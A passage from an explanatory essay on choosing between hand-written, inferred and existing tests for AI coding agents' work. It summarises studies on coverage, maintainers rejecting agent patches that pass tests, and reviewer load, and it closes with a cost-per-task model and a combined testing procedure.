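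Inferred tests are easiest to correct before the agent starts. Changing the expected price of a $100 order from $90 to $100 takes seconds. Once the agent has built the checkout around the wrong rule, the same correction requires changing the code and reviewing it again.

When the success criterion is an existing test suite, the reviewer may still have to check most of the change. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, ran projects' existing tests on merged changes by coding agents, 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python. The tests executed 61.5% of the new or changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, and in 64.8% of the Python changes they executed none of those lines. These figures overstate how much the tests check, since a test can run a line without checking its result.

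Among changes that included both code and tests, the agents' tests raised coverage in only 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python ones. In Java, the old tests often covered every changed line already. In Python, about three-quarters of the changes without a gain included new tests that ran other code. A reviewer with little time could reasonably start with the lines that handle errors, which had the least coverage. Tests never ran 81% of these lines in Python or 86% in Java, though the Java figure comes from only 43 lines.

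### Looking for a test that isn't there

A reader can check a test for errors line by line, but to notice that a test is missing, they need a separate list of cases to compare with the file. Making that list is most of the work of writing tests by hand.

Suppose a model writes eight tests for the shop's discount, with orders of $0, $10, $50, $99, $101, $150, $200 and $500. Every expected amount is correct, and the owner can confirm them all in a few minutes with a calculator. All four discount programs pass, because no order is exactly $100 and a 10% discount on a whole-dollar total never ends in half a cent. The tests look thorough despite these gaps, particularly because they include $99 and $101, on either side of the threshold.

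One remedy is to write the list before opening the test file. In Mitsui's experiment, models rarely found the planted gap when they reviewed a request together with its tests and code, but always found it when they reviewed the requirement itself. People may behave differently, though a plausible set of tests could easily distract them too. Tools can also make an omission visible so that a person can judge it, by reporting a mutant that survived the tests or presenting an input for which candidate programs give different outputs.

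Review time also depends on the number of tests. In the study by Pasternak and colleagues, Claude Code wrote an average of 152 tests for a small project. At half a minute per test, reading them would take 76 minutes, not counting time spent looking for anything missing. The human suites would take about 19 minutes to read.

### What maintainers turned down after the tests passed

In March 2026, METR published a study of how much work remains after a patch passes its tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches. METR used the other 31, which had failed, for a separate check.

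The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers without being told which patches were human-written. The projects had already merged all 47, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of their rejections therefore reflect personal judgement or changed standards, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a raw rate of 34%, for example, gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

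After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. The models' benchmark scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the scores based on the maintainers' decisions, compared with 35 points higher without the adjustment.

METR sorted the main reasons for rejection into three groups:

- The patch did not solve the problem or contained a bug.
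- The patch broke other code.
- The code was poor, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

Better tests could catch many of the problems in the first two groups, which are false acceptances. They would catch little of the poor code, because a badly written program can still behave correctly. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing patches. More of Claude Opus 4's patches had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality.

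METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write patches that maintainers would accept. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

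The 24-point figure also rests on the assumption that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this on the 31 failed patches and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit found many more unfair tests, but it covered only tasks that its model often failed. More false rejections would narrow the gap between the two scores but wouldn't change the finding about patches that passed, which is the one that matters when deciding whether to skip code review.

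### The tests that arrive for review

Agents now write a noticeable share of the tests in some public projects. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita et al., 2026) counted 2,232 commits that added tests to ten TypeScript projects and attributed 16.4% of them to AI. The researchers chose the projects with the most AI-written tests, so this figure doesn't represent open source in general. The share ranged from 1.9% in one of Microsoft's software kits to 100% in a small teaching project, and one project supplied 40% of all the commits. The study also used a strict definition of AI-written, counting a commit as human if even one line of its new tests was written by a person.

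Individually, the AI-written tests were not much harder to read than human ones. Their median length was 12 lines, compared with 11, and they had fewer branches. They had a median of two assertions instead of one, which checks more but can make it harder to see why a test failed.

A much larger study suggests that agents add to test suites more than they maintain them. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, analysed 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, of which 18,375 showed traces of an agent. Across all projects, 60.1% of pull requests with traces of an agent changed tests, compared with 59.4% of those without. Because projects differ in how much they test and how much they use agents, the researchers also compared pull requests of similar size within the same project. In that comparison, the odds that a pull request changed tests were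 1.65 times as high with an agent.

With an agent, the odds of adding tests were 1.50 to 1.58 times as high as without one, depending on what else the pull request changed. The odds of modifying tests were 0.70 to 0.76 times as high, and the odds of deleting them 0.51 to 0.77 times. If this continues, suites will grow and people will do more of the upkeep. Milanese and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the updated behaviour. The shop would have such a test if it raised its threshold to $150 and left the $100 test in place.

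Agents' tests usually include an oracle, meaning a check on the result, and new tests in agent-supported pull requests were more likely to have one than those in the other group. In pull requests that contained only tests, however, the agent-supported tests covered 11.1 percentage points less of the classes they exercised. That result comes from just 11 projects.

Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, tried to measure the quality of such tests without running them. They had a program search 179,732 test files from agents' pull requests and 24,941 from people's for certain patterns. To compare groups of equal size, they also drew a random sample of the agents' files:

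| Measure | Human files | Agent files (random sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions classed as strong | 88.1% | 85.4% |
| Assertions the program didn't recognise | 1.5% | 11.6% |
| Different kinds of edge-case input per file | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Signs of possible unreliability per file | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The agents' files contained more inputs such as zero, empty lists and missing values. They also relied more on random values and on reading or writing files, which can make a test pass on one run and fail on the next. The researchers planned to confirm this by running each suspicious test 100 times, but they report only the patterns.

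The figures for assertions are unreliable. The program couldn't read the plain `assert` statements that pytest users write, and the researchers acknowledge that this invalidates a direct comparison. It found recognisable assertions in only 1,730 of the human files. It also found no negative inputs in either group, which the researchers interpret as a blind spot of both people and agents. A flaw in the search is the more likely explanation. The program searched for the constant −1, but could never have found it because Python's parser represents −1 as a minus sign applied to 1.

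These studies offer reviewers fairly modest guidance. An agent's tests are likely to include the standard edge cases, so a human reviewer is more useful checking business-specific rules. More tests also mean more to read. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that agents' pull requests with tests tended to be larger and take longer to complete than those without, while projects merged both at similar rates.

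### Reviewers with twice the load

People need time to do all of this reading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached it ten months later.

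Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed in several ways:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these percentages and the 3.1-fold growth start from the same months, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number without any human review rose about ninefold.

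The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, as did the share that undid earlier changes. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence that the missing reviews didn't matter, because neither measure captures unnoticed faults or code that is becoming harder to maintain. The researchers also describe the company as an unusually favourable case, with many new repositories and no spending limit on AI tools. They couldn't assign AI use at random.

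Among pull requests that people reviewed, those the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, after allowing for author, month and size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision.

According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people and AI produced together in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. So a team that plans to have someone review inferred tests should check that the reviews happen. For a change as large as Bun's million-line port, reading every line may not be possible.

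Reviewers can save time if they know what a person has already decided. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. Most did not reject a change just because AI had written it. They wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers take on when these are missing.

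The survey relies on self-reports, but it suggests that hand-written tests have an advantage that error rates don't capture. If the $100 test comes with a note that the owner chose full price, the reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct the decision or ask about it. The reviewer can't rely on a generated test with the same expected result until they know where the number came from.

### Asking people only about failures

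A team can also leave tests unread until one fails. Meta does this with its just-in-time catching tests, which compare a proposed change with the code before it. Becker and colleagues generated 22,126 tests with several methods, and only 231 (1%) passed on the old code and failed on the new. Nobody had to read the rest, and Meta doesn't keep the tests afterwards. In a 2026 engineering post, Meta contrasts this with conventional tests, which engineers have to update regularly and for which they must anticipate every future change to the code.

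The team described the change in behaviour and asked engineers whether it was intended, so they didn't have to start by reading the failing tests either. Engineers can answer such a question much faster than they can read test code. They may need only seconds to answer "This used to be true and is now false. Is that expected?", but a question about the changed order of items in a large data structure can take orders of magnitude longer. Becker and colleagues therefore argue that more false alarms are acceptable if each one is easy to dismiss.

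The team's own numbers allow a rough estimate of the review time. If each of the 33 engineers whose change was not a confirmed bug needed five minutes to say so, they would have spent under three hours in total, or about 20 minutes for each of the eight real bugs. This leaves out the work of choosing which failures to ask about. The team had manually analysed 600 changes with failing tests to learn what false alarms look like, although automatic filters later did much of that work.

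Reviewing only failures works best when behaviour should stay the same, because many of the differences a new feature causes are intentional. The study also doesn't include a count of the bugs the tests missed. An agent's change that triggers no failures may be correct, or it may contain a fault the tests didn't reach.

### A cost per task

The choice between sources is easier to discuss if the different kinds of work are in the same unit. Measured in hours, the expected cost of one task is

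*C* = *S*/*n* + *W* + *T* + *R* + *aL* + *rD*

*S* is the time spent setting up a reusable suite, and *n* is the number of tasks it serves. *W* is the time spent writing tests for this task, *T* the time spent reviewing tests and *R* the time spent reviewing code. The chance of a false acceptance is *a*, and *L* is the average loss it causes, with money converted to hours. The chance of a false rejection is *r*, and *D* is the time needed to find out that the test was at fault.

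For an existing suite, *S* should include only what the team still has to spend, such as the time to make the tests run against a new program. Bun's developers had already spent years on their tests, but *S* should exclude that work because it was done whether or not they ported the program. A team without a suite would have to count the full cost of creating one.

As an example with assumed numbers, suppose that writing tests by hand takes 1.5 hours more than reviewing inferred ones, and that it cuts false acceptances from 15% to 5% of tasks. If everything else is equal, writing them pays when

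0.10 × *L* > 1.5

or when a missed error costs more than 15 hours. If the hand-written tests lowered the rate only to 10%, the error would have to cost more than 30 hours.

False rejections can shift the break-even point. Suppose inferred tests wrongly reject 20% of the programs, hand-written tests wrongly reject 5%, and each false rejection takes an hour to diagnose. Hand-written tests then save another 0.15 hours per task, which lowers the break-even point from 15 hours to 13.5.

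The table below applies these assumptions to three tasks. The small feature lets customers add a gift message to an order, and a missed error adds 4 hours of work. The port moves 200 parts of the checkout to another language, with each part counted as one task, and a missed error adds 10 hours. The payment rule is the discount, where a missed error adds 80 hours because the shop has to find and refund the affected customers. Hand-written tests take 2 hours to write, and inferred tests take half an hour to review. Reviewing the code always takes half an hour. The old suite takes 40 hours in total to get running against the port and has the same error rates as hand-written tests.

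| Task and tests | *S*/*n* | *W* | *T* | *R* | *aL* | *rD* | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feature, hand-written | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 2.75 |
| Small feature, inferred | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Part of the port, hand-written | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Part of the port, existing suite | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
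| Payment rule, hand-written | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.05 | 6.55 |
| Payment rule, inferred | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 0.20 | 13.20 |

Inferred tests cost less than hand-written ones for the gift message and twice as much for the payment rule, although writing and reading take the same time in both cases. For the port, reusing the old suite costs less than writing new tests if the suite serves more than 20 parts.

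The formula also shows when it is reasonable to skip reading inferred tests. Suppose that skipping the review raises false acceptances from 15% to 25%. The gift message then takes 1.7 hours instead of 1.8, so the review isn't worth the time. The payment rule takes 20.7 hours instead of 13.2, so its tests should still be reviewed.

False rejections can be a larger burden than missed errors, which people tend to worry about more. If 70 of every 100 patches were correct, the test suites that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in the study by Lu and colleagues would produce about ten times as many false rejections as false acceptances. The false rejections would then be the larger burden overall unless a missed error was at least ten times as burdensome as diagnosing a bad test.

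A team can replace the assumed numbers with its own by recording how long people spend on each task and which failures came from faulty tests. The rate of false acceptances is harder to measure because missed errors go unnoticed until they cause trouble. The team could closely examine a random sample of accepted changes, but if 5% of them were wrong, a sample of 40 would contain only about two errors.

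### Combining the sources

Most tasks in an existing project don't need a single source of tests. The shop could build its discount as follows:

1. Run the existing suite on the current code and record the results. A person sets aside any test that the request is supposed to break, such as one that charges $200 for a $200 order.
2. Write a few tests by hand for the decisions that only the owner can make. Here these are the $100 order, the half-cent and whether gift cards count towards the threshold. The agent may not edit these tests.
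3. Have another model infer more tests from the request and the owner's decisions. These can cover empty baskets, orders with several items, refunds and invalid totals. The owner reads the expected results, beginning with any that the request doesn't settle.
4. Let the agent write the code and run all three groups of tests. It can correct an inferred test, but a person sees every expected result it changes.
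5. Find the new lines that no test runs and review them first, then read the rest of the code for quality.
6. After merging, keep the hand-written tests. Keep an inferred test only if it catches an inserted bug that the other tests miss, because somebody will have to maintain it.

The existing tests protect the $50 order, so nobody has to write new ones for it, and the inferred tests add the routine edge cases that people often leave out. The owner spends time on the three or four questions that neither the old code nor a model can answer.

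How many tests to write by hand still depends on how much time a mistake would waste. Suppose this procedure takes half an hour of writing and half an hour of reading, one hour less than writing everything by hand. A false acceptance of the payment rule would waste 80 hours, so the saving is worthwhile only if the chance of one rises by less than 1.25 percentage points. A cautious owner would write more cases by hand, perhaps adding a discounted order with a later refund. For the gift message, half an hour of writing beyond using inferred tests alone would be worthwhile only if it lowered false acceptances from 15% to below 2.5%, so the owner could leave that feature to the existing and inferred tests.
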